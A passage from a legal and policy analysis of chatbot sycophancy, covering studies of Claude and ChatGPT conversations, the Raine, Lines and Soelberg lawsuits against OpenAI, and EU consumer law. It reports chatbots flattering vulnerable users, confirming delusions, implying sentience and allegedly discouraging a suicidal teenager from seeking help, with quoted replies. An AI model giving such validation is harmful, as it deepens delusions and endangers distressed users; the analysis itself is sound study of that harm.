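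This ban would therefore be hard to apply to an assistant that flattered everyone equally, but real assistants adapt to the user. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, adding a short user profile increased undue agreement. A regulator could repeat that test by sending the same message with and without a profile stating that the user is 14 or has schizophrenia, then comparing the answers. If the assistant flattered the vulnerable user more, the case would closely resemble the migrant example. If it became more careful, the company would have a strong defence. If it flattered both users equally, the regulator would have to argue that the same words have a stronger effect on a vulnerable person, which is an argument about distortion more than exploitation.

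Some evidence from real use suggests that assistants do worse with vulnerable people. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had this potential. But distressed people may simply ask for more reassurance. The same AI model also rated both vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same transcript, so an emotional conversation might score high on both.

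In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had come to psychological harm. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This shows that the chatbots adapted to what these users wanted, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the chatbots treated them differently from healthy users who said the same things.

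### Companies that know about the harm

The Guidelines come closest to the problem of equal treatment in a passage on unintended bias. If biased training data leads a system to disadvantage poor people, the Commission does not automatically regard this as exploitation, but it does if the provider or deployer knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against people in a specific socio-economic situation, knows that these people are reasonably likely to suffer significant harm, and has not taken appropriate corrective measures.

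This passage applies to sycophancy only by analogy. It concerns social and economic disadvantage, not age or illness, and flattering a person with schizophrenia is not obviously unlawful discrimination. A company could fairly object that the Commission limited the passage to conduct that was already illegal. Still, the reasoning carries over quite well. A bartender who gives every customer a free drink isn't exploiting anyone's alcoholism, but he is if he learns that one customer is an alcoholic and keeps serving him free drinks.

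OpenAI and Anthropic know that vulnerable people use their assistants because both have tried to count them. OpenAI also seems to recognise the particular danger of flattery. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company made it more explicit in its rules that ChatGPT should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. Having published that rule, OpenAI would find it difficult to deny knowing why it was needed.

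It also matters whether the company corrected the problem. OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It also tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. By its automated grading, the October 2025 version met the company's standards in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI had chosen these conversations to provoke failures, so the 27% is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the improvement in under two months suggests that a company with OpenAI's resources can correct much of this behaviour when it tries, which weakens any excuse for delay.

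OpenAI had already introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. It has also developed safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but has so far focused them on self-harm and harm to others. The summaries may do little for someone whose delusion grows over months without a threat to anybody, or for the 14-year-old who is gradually giving up her friends.

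Anthropic used its findings on personal guidance to write training scenarios about relationships, based on the kinds of pressure that had made Claude give in. It then gave its models the start of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, though the company can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data.

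A regulator would therefore struggle to argue that either company knew about the problem and did nothing. The analogy is more useful against a company that had collected similar figures and left its assistant unchanged. A company that never collected such figures could argue that it lacked the knowledge the passage requires, but it would still have to address the objective definition of exploitation and whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

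### How many users are affected

The largest published estimates come from OpenAI's October 2025 post, which gives the percentages of weekly users and of all messages that show each sign. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the user percentages to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives the numbers of people in the last column.

| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | People, at 800 million users |
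|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The suicide row also uses two definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. By February 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the rate may have changed.

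These figures describe users' states, not how ChatGPT treated them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer to measuring treatment when they analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In about one in 1,300 (0.076%), they found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The researchers calculate that, at these rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

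Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright invention. Some users claimed to be prophets or to be followed by the security services, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. This is probably the best evidence from ordinary use that an assistant's validation can precede a serious change in behaviour, which the experiments could not show.

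Anthropic's work on personal guidance covers milder cases. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company kept about 639,000 from different users and found 37,657 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, or about 3,400, which is 0.5% of the 639,000. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when the user didn't. A person with a fixed delusion is likely to push back hard, although Anthropic didn't measure that group separately.

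OpenAI's percentages are not comparable with those from the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, because OpenAI's main figures count people over a week and the Claude study counts conversations. A person in crisis who had dozens of conversations in a week would appear once in OpenAI's count but could appear several times in the Claude study's.

### Who reports harm

According to Futurism, Danish psychiatrists searched the records of roughly 54,000 patients with diagnosed mental illnesses. Their study is relevant to Article 5(1)(b) because many of these patients would probably count as disabled. PsyPost reports that the psychiatrists found 181 notes mentioning chatbots, on 126 patients, and judged that 38 of those patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 cases.

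Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000 is 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm, because doctors can only record what patients mention. The records also can't show whether using the chatbot made patients worse or whether they used it more because they were already getting worse. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, still thinks the evidence justifies a warning. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he calls chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Companies will find it harder to claim they couldn't foresee such harm now that a psychiatrist has publicly warned about it.

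The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed suggest that many people who come to harm have no earlier diagnosis of psychosis. Only 5.9% of the reports mentioned one, and clinicians who read the reports suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9%. The 5.9% figure is probably too low, because the questionnaire for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among the 95 people who reported on themselves, 8.4% had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and 54.7% had some psychiatric diagnosis. Whether those people had a disability under the Act would depend on how long the illness had lasted and how much it limited them.

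The clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. It may also have done so in the other 52 without anyone mentioning it. Harm most often began in the second and third quarters of 2025, soon after the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across chats, but the number of users was also growing. Morrin and colleagues stress that the people who filled in the form had chosen to report harm and that nobody verified their accounts. The reports are a reason to investigate, but they can't show how common such harm is.

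Only 13 of the 185 reports concerned someone under 18, perhaps because few teenagers would find the form. Chatbot use is certainly common among teenagers. Moore and colleagues cite surveys of American teenagers in which 13% used generative AI for emotional support and 52% regularly used AI for companionship. Differences in how the surveys worded their questions probably explain much of the gap between those figures. A regulator bringing a case about the 14-year-old would have plenty of evidence that teenagers confide in chatbots, but very little about how the flattery affects them.

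The 19 chat logs show what the most serious cases look like. They contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. Their definition is broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is a more telling figure. The researchers included only people who had shown signs of delusion, so the study can't measure how often such flattery leads to delusion.

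### What classifiers cannot establish

There are too many conversations for people to read, so these studies mostly rely on classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories. OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. If 100 people in a million have the disease, and the test detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, there will be about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one in twelve of the people flagged will be ill. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the real error rates. The number of users with signs of psychosis could be well below 560,000, or above it if many people hide their symptoms.

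Moore and colleagues checked some of their classifier's labels by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent. Role-play caused particular difficulty. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But one level is the difference between "moderate", where the assistant validates a questionable belief, and "severe", where it confirms a delusion.

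Even a perfect classifier would have trouble identifying the people Article 5(1)(b) protects, because a transcript doesn't show a user's age, diagnosis or debts unless the user mentions them. The Claude study's category of severe vulnerability includes bereavement, abuse and relationship crises, which can happen to anyone and so are not in themselves protected. The one-in-300 figure can't be read as the share of conversations with users the ban covers, which might be much smaller.

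Transcripts also provide little evidence of what would have happened without the flattery. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. Sharma, McCain and colleagues regard their counts of actual distortion as a probable lower bound, because someone who follows bad advice and regrets it may never come back to say so. Clinical evidence is similarly limited. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, accepts that sycophancy may reinforce delusions but finds that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

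To show material distortion in a protected group, a regulator would ideally get users' consent to combine their chat logs with their health records, then compare people whose assistants flattered them to different degrees. The Danish psychiatrists had only the health records, and the companies that hold the chat logs usually don't have health records.

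## Lawsuits over harmful ChatGPT conversations

Health records and classifiers can show patterns across thousands of users, but a court deciding a damages claim must determine what happened to one person. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was handling 33 coordinated suits over harm that plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

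The plaintiffs in these cases rely on ordinary American product liability and negligence law, not on laws against manipulation. They therefore don't have to identify a manipulative technique, and they could win because of a fault unrelated to flattery. But they must prove that ChatGPT caused serious harm to a particular person, which would also be among the hardest parts of a case under the AI Act. Much of the public evidence comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, which give one side's account and quote messages chosen by their lawyers.

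### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, set out the case more fully in its *First Amended Complaint*.

The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was confiding in it about anxiety and then about suicide. By March 2025, they say, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. They allege that it validated his despair, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. When Adam said that he was close only to his brother and ChatGPT, it allegedly answered that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the signs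 hidden. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company's systems never ended a conversation.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed five features to make users dependent: sycophancy, memory, human-like mannerisms, a habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability. They allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to give answers that "uncritically flattered and validated users, even in moments of crisis", in order to win their trust and keep them talking.

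The public record supports only part of this. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing its late April 2025 update, which came out two weeks after Adam died. Altman's remark that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic is better evidence, because it covered the March version in use in Adam's last days. The word "engineered" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's written rules for the model, which prohibited sycophancy.

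The Raines have clearer documentary evidence for a different allegation, that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. They say the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm until May 2024, when the new Model Spec required it not to "change or quit the conversation". They say OpenAI then moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section requiring extra care in February 2025. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The timing fits the Raines' theory, but his use might have risen in the same way if his condition was getting worse for another reason. By the Raines' own account, the rules still required ChatGPT to offer crisis resources and not to encourage self-harm.

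### The legal claims

The central claim is defective design. Under California's strict liability rules, a company can be liable for a dangerous product even if it was careful. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o fails both tests. They say no ordinary consumer expects a homework helper to become a child's confidant and then encourage his suicide.

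Neither test requires proof that anyone meant the product to be dangerous, so emergent behaviour is much less of an obstacle here than under a ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. The Raines need their allegations of deliberate choice mainly for punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud. They allege that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of minors.

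Sycophancy seems more like a design defect, such as brakes that fail in every car of the same model, because OpenAI serves the same trained model to huge numbers of people. OpenAI might argue that sycophancy wasn't part of the design because its own rules forbade it. Product law treats departures from the maker's plan, such as a crack in a single bottle, as manufacturing defects. But that argument would help OpenAI little, because manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects too.

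The Raines also claim that OpenAI failed to warn people about emotional dependence and safeguards that weaken in long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". The Raines say a proper warning would have led them to monitor or prevent Adam's use. That is more plausible than a warning changing Adam's own mind months into the relationship. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even users who knew about sycophancy were often misled.

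The plaintiffs' negligence claims concern OpenAI's conduct rather than the product. The plaintiffs argue that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o longer, verified users' ages and built in hard stops for conversations about suicide. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch before a Google event.

Finally, the Raines sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They rely heavily on other laws they say OpenAI broke, including the criminal ban on encouraging suicide and the licensing requirements for psychotherapists. These arguments treat ChatGPT as an unlicensed and dangerous therapist, and its flattery matters mostly as part of how it talks to users.

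### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products. OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it. Focal News describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in the coordinated suits. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that once a court classifies a chatbot as a product, a well-developed and sometimes highly punitive body of law applies.

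The leading early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. She sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, so she made no finding about why Sewell died.

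Conway treated the app as a product, but only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Sycophancy is hard to classify under that distinction. A reply telling a user that he has a divine mission expresses an idea. But if the assistant would have told a sceptical user the opposite, the reply doesn't reflect a consistent position, and the assistant's tendency to agree with each user looks more like a feature of the app. Plaintiffs could show this tendency by sending the model the same claim twice, once as a believer and once as a doubter.

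The company also argued that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protected the chatbot's output. Conway did not accept this argument. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could raise the argument again with more evidence.

Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law stressed that the founders and Google stayed in the case. The case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement did not resolve causation, and a Florida trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind a court in California. The Raines can still cite that ruling as a reasoned example of a judge treating a chatbot as a product.

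### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as calling the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted parts of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's excerpts against them.

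OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards. If so, ChatGPT did not only encourage him. But the Raines don't need to show that every reply was harmful, and a referral loses much of its value if the next message validates the plan. The published figures don't show which messages the referrals answered, but if each of about 100 referrals answered a different one of the 377 flagged messages, roughly three-quarters of those messages received no referral.

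OpenAI also argues that the harm came at least partly from Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and from others' failure to respond to his distress, according to NBC News in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. In California, shared fault usually reduces damages in proportion and does not defeat the claim. A jury may also be reluctant to blame a distressed 16-year-old for not following ChatGPT's good advice when it was allegedly giving him harmful advice too.

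OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier illness is stronger. The company says he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. According to PC Gamer, it also says he had looked for information on suicide elsewhere. The Raines' own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. A victim's existing vulnerability does not ordinarily defeat a claim, but this history makes it harder to prove that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

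The misuse defence seems weaker. OpenAI's filing, as quoted by LexisNexis, refers to "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use, and the company points out that its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent. In California, manufacturers are generally responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. OpenAI had written rules on how ChatGPT should answer suicidal users, so it is very hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

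OpenAI also relies on Section 230, according to The Verge's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. This federal law protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. The defence is difficult to apply here because OpenAI's own model wrote the answers Adam received. OpenAI could reply that a sycophantic answer mostly repeats the user's own thoughts, but that argument would concede much of what the plaintiffs say is wrong with the product.

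### The coordinated suits

In November 2025, two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide and three concerned survivors. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after the upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits, including the Raines', into a single proceeding called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the suits until a coordination trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but it delayed the Raines, whose case was further along than most.

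More plaintiffs followed. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe four private suits filed on 14 October, the same day eight state attorneys general sued. They report that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the private suits to join the coordinated proceeding.

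The number of suits doesn't by itself show that many people independently noticed the same fault, because the shared wording shows that the lawyers have a common theory. When they asked for the suits to be coordinated, the lawyers used the same list of five features as the Raines, including the phrase "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They also told the court that chatbots can "cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The clinical evidence doesn't establish this, because existing reports can't separate cause from coincidence.

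The cases also differ more than a shared theory suggests. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his 15-year-old son, Mathias, towards suicide in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so a newer model presumably wrote the replies. Habib also alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. That would be harmful influence but not sycophancy in the usual sense, where the assistant follows the user's lead, so his case might succeed without showing anything about sycophancy.

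### Michael Lines and the alleged affirmation of a delusion

*Lines v. OpenAI* concerns sycophancy much more directly. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt on 28 March 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o had spent weeks affirming his belief that he was Jesus Christ.

Lines says he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication by autumn 2024. On 1 March 2025 he allegedly wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" but felt lost and couldn't really accept it. According to the complaint, GPT-4o compared his doubts to those of Jesus in the wilderness and suggested that he might be "being prepared for something". When he said he was worried he was "just in a crazy delusion", it allegedly called his experience a spiritual awakening and told him that "doubt is part of the journey".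 Lines also alleges that it later invited him to treat strange reactions from companies as possible confirmation that something divine was at work in him.

If the quotations are accurate and fairly selected, they show a very dangerous form of sycophancy. The alleged answers treated the user's own doubt, which might have led him to a doctor, as further evidence for his false belief. Judging from his messages, Lines also seems to have been wavering, so an honest answer might have changed the outcome.

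Lines says he had a manic episode on a flight on 10 February, before the conversations about being the son of man, and that it was serious enough for the crew to divert the plane. Mania can produce religious delusions without any chatbot, so OpenAI could offer his illness as an alternative explanation and argue that it was already running its course. Lines could answer that someone who had just shown signs of mania especially needed a sober reply. A doctor who knew his history might be able to say how his earlier episodes ended and whether this one was unusual.

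Unlike Adam Raine, Lines can also testify about what he was thinking. Lawyers can ask him whether he believed ChatGPT's replies and whom he would otherwise have asked, though a jury would have to allow for hindsight and his interest in the result. His claims largely match the Raines', but he adds one for negligent undertaking, which rests on the idea that a company that takes on the task of protecting someone must do so with reasonable care.

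Lines's allegations would fit the AI Act's ban on exploiting disability fairly well, since he says he disclosed his illness, but a regulator would still have to show that the assistant exploited it.

### Claims over harm to other people

Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's validation of one person harmed another. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI in the coordinated proceeding, and his estate is suing separately in federal court. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him.

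OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's case because of the state suit. He refused on 13 April 2026, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He reasoned that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. The ruling is procedural and doesn't find that ChatGPT caused either death. Seeborg was right to separate the two questions, because jurors could believe that flattery deepened Soelberg's paranoia and still disagree about whether it led him to kill.

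Adams's estate avoids several of OpenAI's defences, because the case doesn't concern anything she did with ChatGPT and OpenAI can't argue that she ignored its warnings. The estate faces a different obstacle, which is that another person deliberately killed her. Courts often treat such an act as breaking the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe has a more direct argument that the harm was foreseeable. She alleges that she reported her stalker to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. She sued the next day. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's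 chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order is interim and doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

A woman suing OpenAI in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

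### Proving that the person would have acted otherwise

California courts ask whether a defect or careless act was a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it ordinarily doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. This test resembles the AI Act's requirement of material distortion. However, the Commission would accept proof of a likely effect, while the Raines must show that ChatGPT probably changed what Adam himself did.

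No experiment can settle that. Lawyers could send Adam's messages to a less sycophantic model and show the jury its replies, but nobody can know how he would have responded to them. The lawyers would have to look instead for moments when he seemed undecided. The alleged exchange in which he wanted someone to stop him is probably their best evidence, because it suggests that he was ambivalent and that the reply pushed him away from help. OpenAI would point to his years of earlier suicidal thoughts. The experiments on flattery add little for either side, since none of them studied suicidal people.

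A verdict might also fail to settle whether sycophancy is manipulation. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's thoughts and also gave him practical information. A jury could hold OpenAI liable for the information alone, and the verdict wouldn't show whether the jury thought the flattery mattered unless the judge had asked it separate questions about each defect.

### Foreseeability and safer designs

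The Raines' case on foreseeability is stronger than their case on causation. OpenAI had rules for conversations about suicide, which suggests it knew of the danger to users generally. If the allegation about the 377 flagged messages is right, its software also detected danger in this user's conversations. OpenAI could answer that an automatic flag doesn't mean a person knew of the danger, particularly when such systems produce many false alarms. It could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help. The Raines would reply that they are complaining of active encouragement, not a failure to rescue.

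They also say that a safer design was obviously available, because ChatGPT used to refuse requests about self-harm and still refused to reproduce copyrighted books. Those refusals show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse, but not that refusing is always safer. Someone who has told nobody else about their thoughts of self-harm might be worse off if the conversation ended. A less sycophantic assistant could keep talking, decline to agree that the person's family would be better off without them, and keep steering them towards human help.

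OpenAI's later work suggests this was technically possible, since GPT-5 handled difficult mental health conversations far better after the October 2025 update, by OpenAI's own grading. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raines could use the improvement to argue that GPT-4o was defective, but they would still have to persuade the jury that OpenAI could have built something similar before April 2025.

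## Consumer law on unfair and misleading practices

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI must prove that ChatGPT contributed to somebody's death or illness, but a consumer regulator usually has less to prove. Unlike the AI Act, the EU's main consumer law doesn't require significant harm, and regulators in both the EU and the United States generally don't have to show that a company meant to mislead anyone. This makes consumer law a good fit for sycophancy, which may cost many users a little money each without anyone planning it.

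The same flattery could breach both consumer law and the AI Act. The Act leaves other EU bans in force, and the European Commission described the Act's prohibitions in its May 2026 review as mainly filling gaps in existing legislation. But consumer law mostly protects people's decisions about products and services, so it covers flattery that leads a user to buy a subscription far more easily than flattery that influences a personal decision, such as ending a marriage.

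### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It applies before, during and after a sale, and it binds companies outside the EU if they target consumers inside it. National authorities and courts enforce it. Articles 5 to 9 describe four ways in which a practice can be unfair:

- **The general clause (Article 5).** The business falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill, care and honesty that people can reasonably expect of it, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.
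- **Misleading actions (Article 6).** The business gives false information, or presents true information deceptively, about matters such as a product's nature, benefits, risks or expected results.
- **Misleading omissions (Article 7).** The business leaves out or obscures information that the consumer needs.
- **Aggressive practices (Articles 8 and 9).** The business significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure.

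A misleading or aggressive practice must also be likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. The decision may be to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or give it up. The consumer doesn't need to have lost anything.

Article 11 lets authorities act without proof of intention or negligence, and two rulings of the Court of Justice show that good faith does little to protect a company. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency told customers that it had exclusive rights to certain hotel rooms. The hotels had agreed to this by contract but broke the agreement. The Court held that false information can be a misleading practice even if the business took every care to get it right. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for his paid-up period, so he paid two providers for the same days.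 The Court held that this was a misleading practice even though the mistake was unintentional and affected only one customer.

These rulings weaken the position of a company whose assistant flatters people because of its training. Under the AI Act, the company could argue that nobody intended the flattery, or that it was incidental and the company had taken precautions. Neither argument is a defence to a misleading action under Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, though care would count under the Directive's general clause, which includes diligence in its test.

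The standard is the average consumer, as it is under the AI Act. In *Compass Banca*, an Italian lender had offered customers unrelated insurance together with their loans. The Court accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but held that offering the two products together was not unfair in all circumstances. A regulator would therefore have to show that an assistant's praise was likely to distort consumers' choices, not just that people have a weakness for praise and the assistant praises them.

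In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), a Danish television company advertised its monthly price prominently and a separate half-yearly card fee much less so. The Court held that such advertising can mislead if it makes the offer look cheaper than it is. By analogy, an assistant that presents every verdict with confidence and warmth might mislead people about how reliable those verdicts are, even with a disclaimer under the chat window that it makes mistakes.

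At least one consumer authority has applied these rules to a chatbot's answers. In June 2025 Italy's AGCM opened an investigation into DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. A regulator could use the same theory against a company that doesn't warn users about sycophancy.

### The decision to keep a subscription

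The Court reads "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), an Italian supermarket advertised a discounted laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The Court held that the decision to enter the shop counted because it was directly related to the decision to buy. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive goes further and includes continuing to use an online service, for example by scrolling. The Commission now wants to write this interpretation into law, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Opening a chat assistant again could therefore be a transactional decision, even for someone on a free plan.

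Suppose a retired teacher pays €20 a month for an assistant, mainly to get feedback on his novel. The novel is dull, but for ten months the assistant has told him it is nearly ready for publishers. He keeps his subscription because he believes he is getting an editor's opinion. He also tells the assistant about a quarrel with his brother over their mother's house. It assures him that he has been patient and that his brother is exploiting him, and the teacher breaks off contact.

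Staying subscribed is plainly a transactional decision. The teacher has spent €200, which would be far too little for the AI Act but is enough for the Directive. It is harder to say what the company misled him about. Article 6 concerns information about the product, and the assistant praised his novel, which isn't the company's product. His lawyers would answer that he was paying for feedback, so feedback that didn't depend on the quality of his writing misled him about the nature of the service. They could add under Article 7 that the company failed to disclose that the assistant would probably have praised a worse draft too, a fact any subscriber would want to know.

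The company can reasonably reply that printing a dictionary with a wrong definition is not obviously an unfair commercial practice. If every poor answer from an assistant counted as one, consumer authorities would end up regulating the quality of all AI output. The company would say that the teacher's complaint belongs in contract law, where he could argue that the service was not what he paid for. *UPC Magyarország* doesn't fully resolve this, because the cable company's mistake was about the customer's own subscription.

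The reply is much weaker if the company advertises its assistant as an honest critic, or if the flattery is tied to a sale. If the assistant told the teacher that someone with his talent deserved the €100 plan, the praise would be part of a sales pitch, and a regulator could treat it like any other. Such cases may become common as assistants recommend more products and carry more advertising.

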